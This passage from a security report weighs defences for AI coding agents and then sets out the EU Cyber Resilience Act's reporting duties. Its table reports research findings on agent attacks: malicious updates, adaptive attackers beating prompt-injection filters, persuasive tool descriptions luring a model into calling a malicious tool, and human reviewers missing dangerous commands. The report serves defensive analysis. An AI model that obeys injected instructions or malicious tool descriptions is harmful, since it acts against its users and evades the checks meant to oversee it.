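| Allow only approved versions | In the ETUDE experiment, requiring an exact hash match would have blocked every malicious update | How quickly a company can review good updates, which the rule also blocks |
| Ask for approval again after a change | Without such a check, ETUDE's main attack failed in only two of 2,100 runs | Whether people would judge the requests well; testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |
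| Filter for prompt injection | Attackers who adapted beat most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time | How well newer filters and models resist attackers who adapt |
| Ban persuasive tool descriptions | Persuasive descriptions led one model to call a malicious tool in 93.6% of runs | Whether a standard format would prevent this |
| Get bills of materials | An argument only: they help a company find software that contains a known flaw | How often they lead to a faster fix for agents |
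| Sign messages and let them expire | An argument only: this makes altered or repeated requests detectable | How much it helps, since a hijacked agent can sign its own harmful requests |

Approving exact versions is the best-supported recommendation, provided that the agent verifies what it installed. The evidence on filters is consistent with the agencies' cautious wording. The experiment is much stronger evidence of the problem that renewed approval is meant to solve than evidence that renewed approval solves it.

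### What the law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is binding, unlike this advice. It applies to "products with digital elements". McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* describes these as a broad category of software and hardware that connects, directly or indirectly, to another device or network. A coding agent sold in the EU seems to fit this description, but it is less clear whether a free skill that contains only written instructions does.

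The Act takes effect in stages:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties begin, including those on secure design, handling vulnerabilities and assessing new products |

Manufacturers have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send the main notification, according to itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). They report through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Reporting duties start later for organisations that support open-source software, which the Act calls stewards, on 11 December 2027, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

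The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market, even if the manufacturer no longer supports them. The duty to handle vulnerabilities lasts only for the support period, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. If the Act covers Gemini CLI, Google would have to report attacks that it knew were exploiting Plugin4Shell there, but it might not have to fix the flaw once support had ended.

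The current reporting duty would probably not have changed what happened with OpenCode. Anomaly fixed the flaw 17 days after reporting became mandatory, but the duty covers only vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and Infosecurity Magazine mentions no attacks that used this one. Reports also go to the authorities first. Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026) says the law may increase pressure on companies to fix flaws and tell their customers, which is less certain than a requirement to publish an advisory.

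From December 2027, the Act should make manufacturers do more of the checking before they sell a product. Cyber Exchange's *From Across the Channel* says that some products important for cybersecurity may need outside assessment, and that national authorities will enforce the rules. These duties apply mainly to those who make and sell products. They don't cover which skill the invoice assistant's company may install, which tools it may combine or how much the assistant may pay without asking the clerk.
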